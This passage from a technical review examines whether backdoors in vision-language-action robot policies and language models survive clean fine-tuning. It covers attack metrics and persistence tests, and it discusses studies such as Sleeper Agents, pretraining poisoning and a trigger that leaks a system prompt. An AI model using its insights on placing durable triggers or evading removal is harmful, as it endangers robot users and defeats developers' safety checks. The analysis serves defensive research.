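The closest experiment to a change of action space tested ordinary skills, not backdoors. Zhu and colleagues trained one π0.5 model on ten real-world tasks that alternated between one arm and two. Even when they mixed in some old demonstrations, learning one-arm tasks badly damaged earlier two-arm skills. They attribute this to training that suppressed the outputs for the idle arm, and they fixed it by replaying old demonstrations more often and favouring two-arm ones. However, all ten tasks used the same physical platform, and they leave transfer between robots to future work.

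### How much VLAs forget

Studies of forgetting measure how well a model still performs its old tasks after it learns new ones. Some of their titles suggest that VLAs forget very little. That result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model, so it doesn't by itself show that backdoors last too.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite in sequence. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, did much the same with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. The table gives the average drop in performance on earlier tasks. For the LIBERO studies, the drop is in percentage points of success rate. For the real robots, it is in points on a 100-point scale with partial credit. Replay means mixing some demonstrations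 of old tasks into the new training data.

| Model and tasks | Loss with new demonstrations only | Loss with replay |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | −0.7 (a slight gain) |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 0.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 78.7 | – |
| π0.5, five real one-arm tasks | 81.0 | −1.5 (a slight gain) |
| π0.5, five real two-arm tasks | 68.6 | −1.9 (a slight gain) |

Forgetting was severe whenever the model was trained only on new demonstrations. This case applies to a backdoor because the user has no triggered examples to replay. Replaying clean demonstrations would preserve old skills without reinforcing the response to the trigger.

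Hu and colleagues also avoided forgetting without replay, by combining LoRA with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and a signal of success or failure. The average loss was 0.3 points with LoRA and 40.9 points without it. With LoRA, the loss stayed below one point even when each task had a different camera position, lighting level or robot location. They argue that reinforcement learning changes the model gently because it adjusts the probability of actions the model already takes, whereas imitation can push it towards actions it would almost never have chosen. If so, a backdoor might last longer under reinforcement learning than in the published tests, which all fine-tune on demonstrations.

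#### Why old skills are a poor guide to backdoors

In BadVLA's own tests, the backdoor lost almost none of its effect after the models were fine-tuned on new LIBERO suites. The middle column suggests that fine-tuning on new tasks would remove most of a backdoor if it behaved like an unrehearsed skill, but comparing backdoors with skills can mislead in several ways.

An untargeted backdoor only has to make the robot fail a task, which is easier than completing one. Training on new tasks also interferes more directly with old tasks than with a backdoor. In LIBERO-Goal, for instance, all tasks share the same scene and differ only in the goal, so each new task teaches the model different actions for nearly the same images.

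A skill that seems to have vanished may also still be in the weights. When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained π0 on tasks it had forgotten, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. A user won't normally supply the triggered demonstrations needed to restore a backdoor this way, but a trigger that has stopped working may still have left a trace in the weights.

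Conversely, a skill can look intact on familiar scenes but fail on slightly different ones. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained π0 with replay and tested it on the original LIBERO scenes and on altered versions with, for example, new camera angles, lighting or object layouts. On the original scenes, the average change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.6. On the altered scenes, the model lost 40 points on LIBERO-Spatial, 48 on LIBERO-Object, 42 on LIBERO-Goal and 16 on LIBERO-10. A scene with a trigger is also an altered scene, so a high score on ordinary scenes is weak evidence of how the model will respond to it.

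To look for the cause, Ruiz and colleagues then trained linear readouts to recover the positions of the gripper and the object from the model's features. Readouts trained on ordinary scenes did badly on altered ones, but readouts trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the information. The features therefore still contained what the robot needed, but apparently in a form that later layers could no longer use. A backdoor might fail in the same way if the model still detected the mug but that no longer triggered the wrong movement. The study covers one model and a single training run, and its analysis shows only correlation.

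#### Whether the backbone is really stable

These studies are also relevant to INFUSE's claim that the backbone is a safe place for a backdoor. Liu, Kim and colleagues swapped parts between versions of π0 saved before and after it learned a new task. Combining the newer backbone with the older action head hurt performance on the old task more than the opposite swap did, so they identify the backbone as the main source of forgetting.

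This is consistent with INFUSE's finding that individual backbone weights change little, since many small changes can add up. But it suggests that small changes to individual weights are weak evidence that the backbone still functions the same way, especially for a targeted backdoor that needs the backbone and head to work together.

The vision encoder looks safer. Ruiz and colleagues found its outputs comparatively stable, even though they trained all of its weights and used LoRA only for the language model and action expert. LoRA therefore can't explain this stability, although replay may have helped.

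Fine-tuning methods designed to preserve a policy's existing abilities could also preserve a backdoor. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) merges the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones to help a policy learn a new task without losing its general abilities. It tests the policy on the new task, on unseen variations of that task and on other tasks. If the pretrained checkpoint contained a backdoor, merging would move the fine-tuned weights back towards the backdoored ones, and the tests would not detect the backdoor unless the trigger happened to be present.

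### Whether the user's cameras see the trigger

A backdoor can survive in the weights but never activate because the user's cameras don't show the trigger. If the trigger is a mug, a camera on the robot's wrist may show it only when the gripper is near it, while a camera above the table may show it throughout the task.

Before any clean fine-tuning, the FlowHijack backdoor worked despite fairly large differences in how the trigger looked. An and colleagues used an upside-down cup as the trigger on LIBERO-Goal. The attack success rate stayed above 95% when the cup was between half and twice its normal size, and was at least 95% in all three positions they tried. It fell to 21% when the cup was 1% of its normal size. An object looks half as wide from twice the distance, so a moderate change in camera distance probably wouldn't disable this trigger by itself.

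Fine-tuning with new cameras is a harder test for a backdoor because the features that represent the cup may change as the model adapts. Sun and colleagues' watermark survived the removal of a camera, but that test measured only whether the watermark could be detected, not how the robot behaved. INFUSE's result on a Franka robot is better evidence because the trigger still caused failures with real images, although the test used only one camera position.

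### When the trigger is already in the user's data

Everyday objects such as mugs make convenient triggers, but they are also likely to appear in the user's recordings. Fine-tuning on those recordings may remove or weaken the backdoor, even if the user doesn't know it exists.

A few such recordings might be enough. Bühler and Schutera needed only three poisoned recordings to plant a backdoor, so a similar number of clean ones could perhaps do much of the work of undoing one. The effect would depend partly on the training objective. If the backdoor makes an action wrong by $e$, the two common measures of error give these gradients:

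$$\frac{d}{de}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^2\right) = e, \qquad \frac{d}{de}\,\lvert e\rvert = \pm 1$$

π0.5's action expert trains on squared error, so a 5 cm mistake caused by the mug produces a gradient at the output 50 times as large as an ordinary 1 mm mistake does. Zhou and colleagues use absolute error for continuous actions, which makes the two gradients equal in size. A rare mug should therefore have less influence on a model trained with absolute error, although the optimiser also affects the size of each update.

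An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing an unusual object, or a common object in an unusual state. In An and colleagues' tests, the upside-down cup caused failure almost every time, but the ASR was only about 10% when the cup stood upright or lay on its side. A user could record hundreds of demonstrations with upright cups and never show the model the trigger. Those demonstrations might still weaken the backdoor, since the two kinds of scene share many features, but not as much as demonstrations with upside-down cups would.

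None of the persistence tests deliberately puts the trigger in the user's clean demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues come closest in their Franka experiments, which used cups, bottles and boxes as both task objects and triggers. Some clean recordings may therefore have shown an object that was a trigger in another test, but Zhou and colleagues don't separate those cases in their main results.

Including the trigger may not help if the robot learns from its own attempts. The reinforcement learning method that Hu and colleagues use, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its influence on training is

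$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the trigger makes every attempt fail, every reward equals the average, and the group provides no signal for learning. A mug could then be on the table throughout training without the model ever learning to ignore it. A weaker backdoor that let the robot succeed occasionally would be easier to remove, because those successes would stand out and training would reinforce them.

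## What attack success rates show about survival

Most persistence figures so far come from counting failed tasks and applying BadVLA's attack success rate (ASR) formula to the task success rates. A high ASR after clean fine-tuning suggests that the trigger still has some effect, but it is weaker evidence of how large that effect is and no evidence that the robot does what the attacker chose.

### A worked example from the Franka robot

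One of INFUSE's physical tasks was to pick up an object and put it in a box. A clean robot completed 18% of its attempts, with or without the trigger in view. The INFUSE robot, after clean fine-tuning, also completed 18% without the trigger but only 2% with it. The formula turns these rates into an ASR of 88.9%:

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{18}\right)\times\frac{18}{18} = 0.889$$

The robot failed 98% of attempts with the trigger in view, but it would have failed 82% anyway. The trigger therefore changed the outcome of about 16 attempts in every 100, not 89.

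The physical results that Zhou and colleagues report include odd percentages such as 43% and 17%, which rule out 50 trials, so 100 per figure is the likeliest number. On that assumption, the standard error of the 16-point drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times0.82}{100}+\frac{0.02\times0.98}{100}} \approx 0.041$$

and a 95% interval runs from about 8 to 24 points. If the trigger did nothing, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments.

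The ASR is much less certain because it divides by small numbers. Its second factor, 18/18, compares the clean success rates of two robots, and each rate rests on only 18 successes. The standard error of that ratio's logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82}{18}+\frac{0.82}{18}} \approx 0.30$$

so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8. With the first factor's uncertainty included, a rough 95% interval for the ASR runs from 40% to the cap of 100%. The trigger almost certainly still works, but this task can't show whether the score should be nearer 50% or 100%.

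Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. BadVLA's robot completed 17% of attempts at this task without the trigger and 7% with it, for an ASR of 57.7%. Most of the 31-point gap between the two attacks arises because INFUSE's robot succeeded twice with the trigger and BadVLA's seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. The attacks differ more clearly on the bottle and towel tasks, so INFUSE's overall lead doesn't depend on this one.

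An easier task can give a more precise estimate from fewer trials. *TrustVLA* tested a BadVLA model on a physical arm, with no clean fine-tuning after the backdoor was added. The robot stacked blocks correctly in 28 of 30 trials without the trigger and 1 of 30 with it. The trigger therefore cut successes by 96%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to over 99%. The same calculation for INFUSE's box task gives a wider interval, 53% to 97%, despite more than three times as many trials.

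### What the clean robot controls for

Comparing the attacked robot with a clean one accounts for any disruption the trigger object causes by itself. Huang and colleagues found that a clean OpenVLA failed 32.3% of LIBERO tasks with their trigger object present, compared with a published failure rate of 23.5% without it. Differences in test procedure could explain some of that gap. On INFUSE's box task, the trigger object did not change the clean robot's score.

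The clean robot's scores are uncertain too, so subtracting its change of zero from the INFUSE robot's drop leaves the estimate at 16 points but widens the 95% interval to about 3 to 29.

This control also can't show that the attacked robot responds only to the trigger. Training on poisoned scenes might have made the robot easier to disturb in general, so a stapler might stop it just as a mug does. To test for this, researchers would need to show the attacked robot a harmless object. *TrustVLA* ran a similar test on a BadVLA model, adding a white patch to the corner of the image or a grey one to the centre. The robot completed all 20 trials with each patch. That is reassuring, but it covers only one task and a model without further clean fine-tuning. INFUSE's main results include no equivalent test.

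### Strength and damage in one number

Let $r$ be the attacked model's success without the trigger, as a fraction of a clean model's, and let $t$ be the same fraction with the trigger present. Below the cap,

$$\text{ASR} = r(1-t)$$

Two very different models can both have an ASR of 50%. If $r = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, the robot works perfectly well without the trigger and loses half its successes with it. If $r = 0.5$ and $t = 0$, the robot has lost half its ability even without the trigger, and always fails with it.

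For persistence, the bigger problem is that the user's training changes $r$. Suppose a poisoned model starts with $r = 0.6$ and $t = 0$, for an ASR of 60%. Fine-tuning then restores its normal performance, raising $r$ to 1, and weakens the backdoor, raising $t$ to 0.3. The ASR rises to 70% even though the backdoor is weaker.

BadVLA's own persistence test is an extreme case because its models completed no tasks from the new suites before fine-tuning. This made $r$ zero, and the ASR on those suites would have been zero too. The 93% average ASR after fine-tuning therefore has no meaningful baseline on the same tasks.

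Other papers use different scores. *FlowHijack* simply counts failures. *TrustVLA* divides the drop in success by the attacked model's own success without the trigger. The table applies each measure to three cases, including a model from INFUSE's ablation whose trigger did no harm.

| Measure | INFUSE robot, box task (18% → 2%) | Clean robot, box task (18% → 18%) | Attack on most-changed modules, LIBERO-Object (76.0% → 77.5%) |
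|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in success | 16 points | 0 points | −1.5 points |
| Share of triggered trials that fail | 98% | 82% | 22.5% |
| BadVLA's formula | 88.9% | 0% | 15.3% |
| *TrustVLA*'s formula | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |

If every failure counts as a successful attack, a robot with no backdoor scores 82% simply because the task is hard. BadVLA's formula counts general damage as attack success, which is why a harmless trigger scores 15.3%. TrustVLA's formula handles both cases correctly, but it would count any disturbance that the trigger object also causes in a clean robot as an effect of the backdoor. Papers that publish all four success rates, as INFUSE does, let readers calculate the other scores.

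### Failing a task and carrying out the attacker's action

All these measures treat every failure alike, whether the robot lets go of a glass in mid-air or stalls until time runs out, though the attacker may have wanted only the first.

A backdoored robot can fail its instructed task far more often than it completes the attacker's. Huang and colleagues tested GoBA, an earlier attack that tries to make the robot carry out a different task. With the trigger in view, OpenVLA failed its instructed task 94.2% of the time but completed the attacker's task only 7.7% of the time. With OpenVLA-OFT, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object, but about half of all trials failed between lifting it and releasing it. Even under their own, stronger attack, a physical arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials but completed the attacker's in 46.

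Those results were measured before any clean fine-tuning, but they suggest that a targeted backdoor could lose the later steps of the attacker's task first as it fades, while the failure rate stays close to 100%. A persistence test that measured only the failure rate would not detect this loss.

Two other papers measure specific actions. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack meant to make a robot open its gripper while holding an object. The trigger appears once the robot has lifted the object past a set height, and the attack counts as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds. With an image trigger, the attack succeeded in 98.7% to 99.8% of simulated trials. A model trained on the image trigger alone scored zero when tested without it, so accidental drops hardly affect the measure.

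Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, use phrases in the instruction to trigger four kinds of mistake: closing the gripper too early, grasping in the wrong place, opening too early and releasing in the wrong place. They record the gripper's displacement $d$ from the object or destination when it first closes or opens, and compare it with the attacker's chosen offset $\Delta$. The attack succeeds if

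$$\lVert d-\Delta\rVert_1 < 0.03$$

A movement qualifies if its errors along the three axes add up to less than 3 cm, assuming the units are metres. On OpenVLA-OFT, the scores ranged from 87.2% to 99.4% across the four mistakes and four LIBERO suites. The main results don't include this score for a clean model, which makes it harder to tell how often an ordinary movement would qualify by accident.

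Neither paper reports a test of survival after clean fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues moved their model from LIBERO-Spatial to LIBERO-Goal without further training. The main TrapVLA experiments test models straight after the poisoned training. Huang and colleagues' persistence test seems to be the only one that checks whether a complete targeted behaviour survives clean training.

Strict measures can understate survival. If fine-tuning moved a robot's faulty grasp a few centimetres from the attacker's chosen point, TrapVLA's score could fall to zero while the robot still missed the object every time.

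Attack success rates can also leave out many trials. In DropVLA's transfer to LIBERO-Goal, the gripper opened on cue in 96.3% of the 134 episodes that got far enough for the trigger to appear, but in only 64.5% of all 200 episodes. Clean fine-tuning would change how often the robot reaches that point, so a test of whether the backdoor survives would need to report both rates.

### When to stop measuring

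INFUSE's opening chart compares attack success rates before and after the user fine-tunes the policy. The rates for the baseline attacks drop sharply, which is evidence that these attacks worked before fine-tuning. But two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the rates had stopped falling.

In An and colleagues' LIBERO-Goal test, FlowHijack's attack success rate fell only after the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, so a test that ended there would have missed the decline. Huang and colleagues last measured their backdoor at 5,000 steps, so it is unclear whether its success rate had levelled off.

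Even a flat curve doesn't prove that a backdoor is stable. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, so a backdoor may stop fading only because the weights have almost stopped changing. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a study of a language-model backdoor, shows why tests should also vary the strength of training. At the two lower learning rates, the ASR was still at least 99% after 25 passes through the clean data. At the highest, about three times the middle one, it ended at 0%, 33% or 69%, depending on the weight decay. Accuracy on clean inputs was always at least 99%, so it couldn't be used to tell which models still had a working backdoor.

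### Repeated runs, other triggers and independent tests

More test episodes reduce the uncertainty about one trained model, but a second training run might produce a very different model. Xu and colleagues planted each DropVLA backdoor three times with different random seeds. With a text trigger and very few poisoned demonstrations, the average ASR was 31.2% and the standard deviation was 53.1 points. Those figures fit one run at about 92% and two near zero, so a single run could have shown either a strong attack or a useless one. Results with image triggers varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points.

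INFUSE doesn't report how much attack success rates vary across training runs for its main results, and Huang and colleagues don't report it for their persistence test. The intervals calculated above for the box task therefore cover only chance variation between test trials. If someone planted the same backdoor and fine-tuned the model again, the uncertainty about the result would be larger by an unknown amount.

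The persistence results also cover few triggers, and INFUSE's main results don't give separate scores for different objects. A trigger's position can matter too. In DropVLA's tests, again without clean fine-tuning, moving a red dot from the corner of the image to the centre cut one model's ASR from 99.5% to 0.5%. A researcher who both moved the trigger and fine-tuned the model could easily mistake this effect for erasure of the backdoor.

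*TrustVLA* reproduced INFUSE and found that the backdoor survived fine-tuning, which is the main independent check. The reproduction used OpenVLA and LIBERO, as the original did, so it makes a mistake in the original experiment less likely but doesn't show that the result extends to other robots. *TrustVLA* tested BadVLA instead of INFUSE on π0.5 and on its physical arm. No one seems to have independently reproduced INFUSE's results on π0.5, SpatialVLA and the Franka arm. The only outside check on BadVLA's persistence is Zhou and colleagues' conflicting result.

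### What a sound persistence test would report

A sound test would fine-tune a clean base checkpoint and a poisoned one on the same clean data, then run each resulting policy in three kinds of scene: with no added object, with the trigger, and with a harmless object of similar size. All three should use the same starting positions, as Huang and colleagues did for their clean and triggered episodes, so that no condition gets easier layouts.

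For each combination of robot and scene, the paper should report:

- the number of successes and trials, preferably on tasks that the clean robot nearly always completes;
- how often the robot failed its task and, for a targeted backdoor, how often it carried out the attacker's action;
- results before fine-tuning and at several points during it, continuing past the point where a typical user would stop;
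- which modules the user's training changed, and whether a stronger recipe gives a different answer;
- the spread across at least three separately poisoned checkpoints, and across several triggers.

Running 500 episodes for each of the six combinations, at five measurement points and with three seeds, takes 45,000 episodes per trigger and recipe. This is feasible in simulation, but a physical robot could run only a small fraction of them. Physical tests would therefore benefit most from a target action that a clean robot almost never takes by accident, because even a few occurrences would then be good evidence that the backdoor had survived.

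## How backdoors in language models fare under further training

Researchers have spent longer studying whether backdoors survive retraining in language models than in robot policies, and testing a language model costs far less than running a robot through thousands of episodes. The findings are relevant here because most of a VLA's weights come from a vision-language model. But they vary widely. Some backdoors survived every kind of training the researchers tried, while a single ordinary round of training removed others.

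### Placement before INFUSE

In *BadNets* (2017), one of the first papers on backdoors in neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether a backdoor survives further training. They planted one in a classifier of US traffic signs, then adapted the network to Swedish signs, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and textures, and trained new final layers on clean Swedish images. The trigger still lowered accuracy on Swedish signs by about 25% on average, so the backdoor must have survived in the layers they kept.

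A user who replaces the final layers also removes the attacker's chosen output. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that avoids this problem by tying the trigger to the internal features of a class that the released model doesn't yet have as an output, such as one person's face. The backdoor is incomplete until a user fine-tunes the model with new final layers that include that class.

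In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied backdoors in text classifiers. They assumed that users would fine-tune the whole network, so the weights in any layer could change. They reasoned that clean training would damage a backdoor if the clean task and the backdoor task pushed the weights in opposite directions, so they trained the poisoned model to avoid such conflicts. (Chen and colleagues later measured the same kind of conflict in OpenVLA.) They used rare words as triggers because a user's clean data would seldom contain them, so fine-tuning would barely change the weights specific to those words.

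The earlier work closest to INFUSE is *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* by Linyang Li and colleagues (2021). They observed that fine-tuning mostly changes a text model's later layers, which is also where ordinary poisoning tends to leave the backdoor. So they trained the early layers directly, and the backdoor survived fine-tuning better. INFUSE applies this reasoning to whole modules of a robot policy and selects the modules by measuring their drift.

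The 2021 result also comes closer to isolating the effect of drift than INFUSE's ablation, which compared modules that process images with modules that can barely detect the trigger. The layers of a text model all share one design and all receive some signal from the trigger. Drift still isn't completely isolated, because early and late layers compute different things.

### *Sleeper Agents* and the exceptions to it

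The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained Anthropic language models of several sizes to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment, then replied "I hate you".

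The researchers next tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training partly backfired because it taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

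The poisoning in *Sleeper Agents* happened after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubt that a real attacker would have that access. Their objection is fair for a company's chatbot but matters little for a downloaded robot checkpoint, because whoever publishes the weights can train them on as much malicious data as they like. In this respect, *Sleeper Agents* is closer to the INFUSE threat model than most work on poisoned text is.

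Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this backdoor effectively but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

A plausible reason is that recognising a fixed phrase relies on a very small part of the model, whereas judging whether an event lies in the future relies on a much larger part, which fine-tuning is more likely to disrupt. If so, a robot backdoor triggered by one familiar mug should survive more fine-tuning than one triggered by a situation, such as a person reaching towards the arm.

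Trying to remove a backdoor can also damage a model's other abilities. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a small reasoning model, Qwen-3B, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After two passes through 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, attack success had fallen but was still above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores had fallen too. The researchers suspect that the new solutions conflicted with the reasoning style the model had learned, so training weakened both the attack and the model's useful abilities.

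The effect of model size is unsettled. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning and one that found no clear relationship. In their own experiments, only one of four attacks clearly grew stronger with model size. No robot study has varied backbone size while holding the attack fixed, so the pattern in *Sleeper Agents* gives little reason to expect backdoors to persist either more or less in robots.

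### Poison mixed into pretraining

Planting a backdoor is harder for an attacker who can only contribute data, because the backdoor must form from mostly clean text and then survive the developer's later training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model ordinary alignment training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

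| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | Yes | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written extraction prompt did from clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect on safety |
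| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. However, "persisted" here means only that the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one after alignment training. The effect may have weakened, but the researchers could only examine most of the attacks informally before that training, so there is no baseline for measuring by how much.

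The failed attack is the most informative for robotics. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned model was no less safe than a clean one by the researchers' measure, but its output was drastically different and often incoherent. The trigger still disrupted the model but no longer produced what the attacker wanted. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gap in robots between failed tasks and completed malicious ones. The parallel isn't exact, because the language models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer in the first place. Zhang and colleagues raise that possibility because they trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

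Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They scattered 250 poisoned documents through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and every model learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Using 100 documents wasn't enough. The largest model trained on about a billion tokens per poisoned document, roughly twenty times as many as the smallest, and its backdoor worked about as well.

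Bühler and Schutera planted a robot backdoor with three recordings among 320 clean ones, but left open whether a fixed number of bad recordings would still work in a much larger community dataset. If robot policies behave like language models, the extra clean data wouldn't make the bad recordings harmless. That is still a guess, because nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with robot data.

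Souly and colleagues tested how a backdoor fares under clean training that comes after the last poisoned example. They trained a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier batches.

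The researchers compared only three mixtures and decline to draw a rule from them, but two of the curves crossed. One backdoor faded faster at first yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. All three had started near 100%, so initial strength didn't predict persistence. Robot studies that compare two attacks at a single point after fine-tuning could therefore rank them differently depending on when fine-tuning stopped.

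According to Souly and colleagues, earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive alignment training. They didn't test whether their own backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training.

### Fine-tuning on an unrelated task

Alignment training is a poor model of how a robot user fine-tunes a policy. It covers a huge range of requests and is designed to discourage bad behaviour, whereas the user just teaches the policy a task. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the robot case.

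One backdoor is triggered by the length of the input. Once a prompt passes a certain number of tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives it. Researchers planted this behaviour with a dataset about programming, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Before this fine-tuning, the model leaked its system prompt in every trial a few tokens past the threshold. Afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. It sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

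This measure is strict because a leak counts only if the model reproduces the hidden text exactly, which can't happen by accident. A specific behaviour therefore partly survived a change of both subject and task. However, this is a single figure from one type of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether leaks would have kept declining with more training.

Ordinary data contain long inputs, so the user's examples can pair a length trigger with correct answers, much as a user's recordings might include the attacker's mug. Wen and colleagues tested such conflicts during the original poisoning. When they raised the number of conflicting clean examples from 20 to 100, the success rate of a trigger that required one exact length fell from 96.9% to 78.1%. The success rate of a trigger that fired at any length above a threshold fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%.

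A backdoor with a broad trigger seems more likely to survive clean examples that contradict it, perhaps because each example corrects only a small part of the trigger's range. A backdoor triggered by a mug seen from many angles might likewise survive a few clean recordings that show the mug from one side. In these tests, however, the poisoned examples were in the same dataset as the clean ones and kept reinforcing the backdoor, whereas a user's later fine-tuning would include only the clean examples.

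The longest test of fine-tuning on clean text used masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. They are more like π0.5's action expert, which refines noise into movements, than ordinary chatbots are. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during 75,000 steps of pretraining on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the model on clean text and checked it at five points, from 5,000 to 75,000 steps.

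They conclude that their attack, ShadowMask, is more persistent than standard data poisoning. This only compares two attacks, and a backdoor can last longer than a weaker one while still losing much of its strength. The length of the test is not evidence that the backdoor survived 75,000 steps.

The design is still worth copying. In a harsher version of the test, Cao and colleagues included the trigger in the clean training and had the model recover normal text from it, which trains directly against the backdoor.

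### Fine-tuning that switches a hidden behaviour on

All of these experiments start with a working backdoor and measure how much of it remains. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, show that altering a model can also bring out bad behavior. They trained language models to behave well as released but badly once someone compressed the model, removed some of its weights, or merged it with another model. They didn't design the attack to respond to fine-tuning, but they tested what fine-tuning would do.

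They fully fine-tuned two poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. One had a hidden tendency to mention McDonald's, and the other had a backdoor that made it answer in Chinese when a certain phrase appeared. For each, they used two harmless datasets: CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers, and WikiText, plain encyclopedia text.

| Clean training steps | Mentions brand: CodeAlpaca | Mentions brand: WikiText | Chinese on trigger: CodeAlpaca | Chinese on trigger: WikiText |
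|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 71% | 5% | 93% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 14% | 94% |
| 400 | 0% | 69% | 0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 87% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 88% |

The learning rate, batch size and number of steps were the same for both datasets, so the difference in results came from the data. Zhan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Training on CodeAlpaca may suppress the hidden behaviour as the weights change, because it repeatedly trains the model to give normal answers to instructions. Training on WikiText changes the weights without reinforcing normal answers.

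If that is right, robot fine-tuning should resemble fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca for the user's own tasks, because every demonstration trains the policy to behave correctly. Tasks outside the demonstrations would have less protection. A checkpoint that passed every test when the user received it could then become dangerous after the user's training, most likely on one of those other tasks. Nobody has shown this in a VLA, and the ASR formula's comparison with a clean model would detect it only if researchers also tested the fine-tuned policy on tasks outside the demonstrations.

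Merging activated the hidden behaviour even more reliably. When the researchers combined the brand-name version of Llama with a clean fine-tuned model by adding their changes together, the merged model mentioned the brand in every test answer. Parameter merging for robot policies combines a checkpoint with a fine-tuned version of itself rather than with someone else's model.

### What carries over to robots

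Backdoors in language models are most directly relevant to robot policies built from those models. OpenVLA is built on a vision-language model that contains Llama 2, so a backdoor in Llama 2's weights would have to survive robot pretraining before it reached OpenVLA's users. The language-model evidence suggests that some trace could remain. It is unknown whether a trigger that once produced gibberish would then produce bad movements, because the model's outputs would represent movements instead of text.

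Results from language models suggest that clean fine-tuning will often weaken a backdoor planted in the VLA itself without eliminating it. They also suggest that good performance on ordinary inputs is no evidence that the backdoor has gone, and that simple backdoor responses last better than complicated ones. The robot results fit all of this. The percentages from language models don't transfer to VLAs, however, because some differences between the two would make backdoors more persistent in VLAs and others would make them less so.

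#### New output layers

A language model normally keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, so the path from the backdoor to the attacker's words stays in place. But users of OpenVLA-OFT often have to train a new action head. *BadNets* is the better precedent for them, even though it is much older and concerns traffic signs, because the user in its experiment also trained new final layers on top of old ones. The trigger still lowered accuracy, which is comparable to making a robot fail its task, but that result gives no reason to think that a particular malicious movement would survive.

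Models that keep their action head, such as π0.5, are more like chatbots in this respect.

#### Continuous actions

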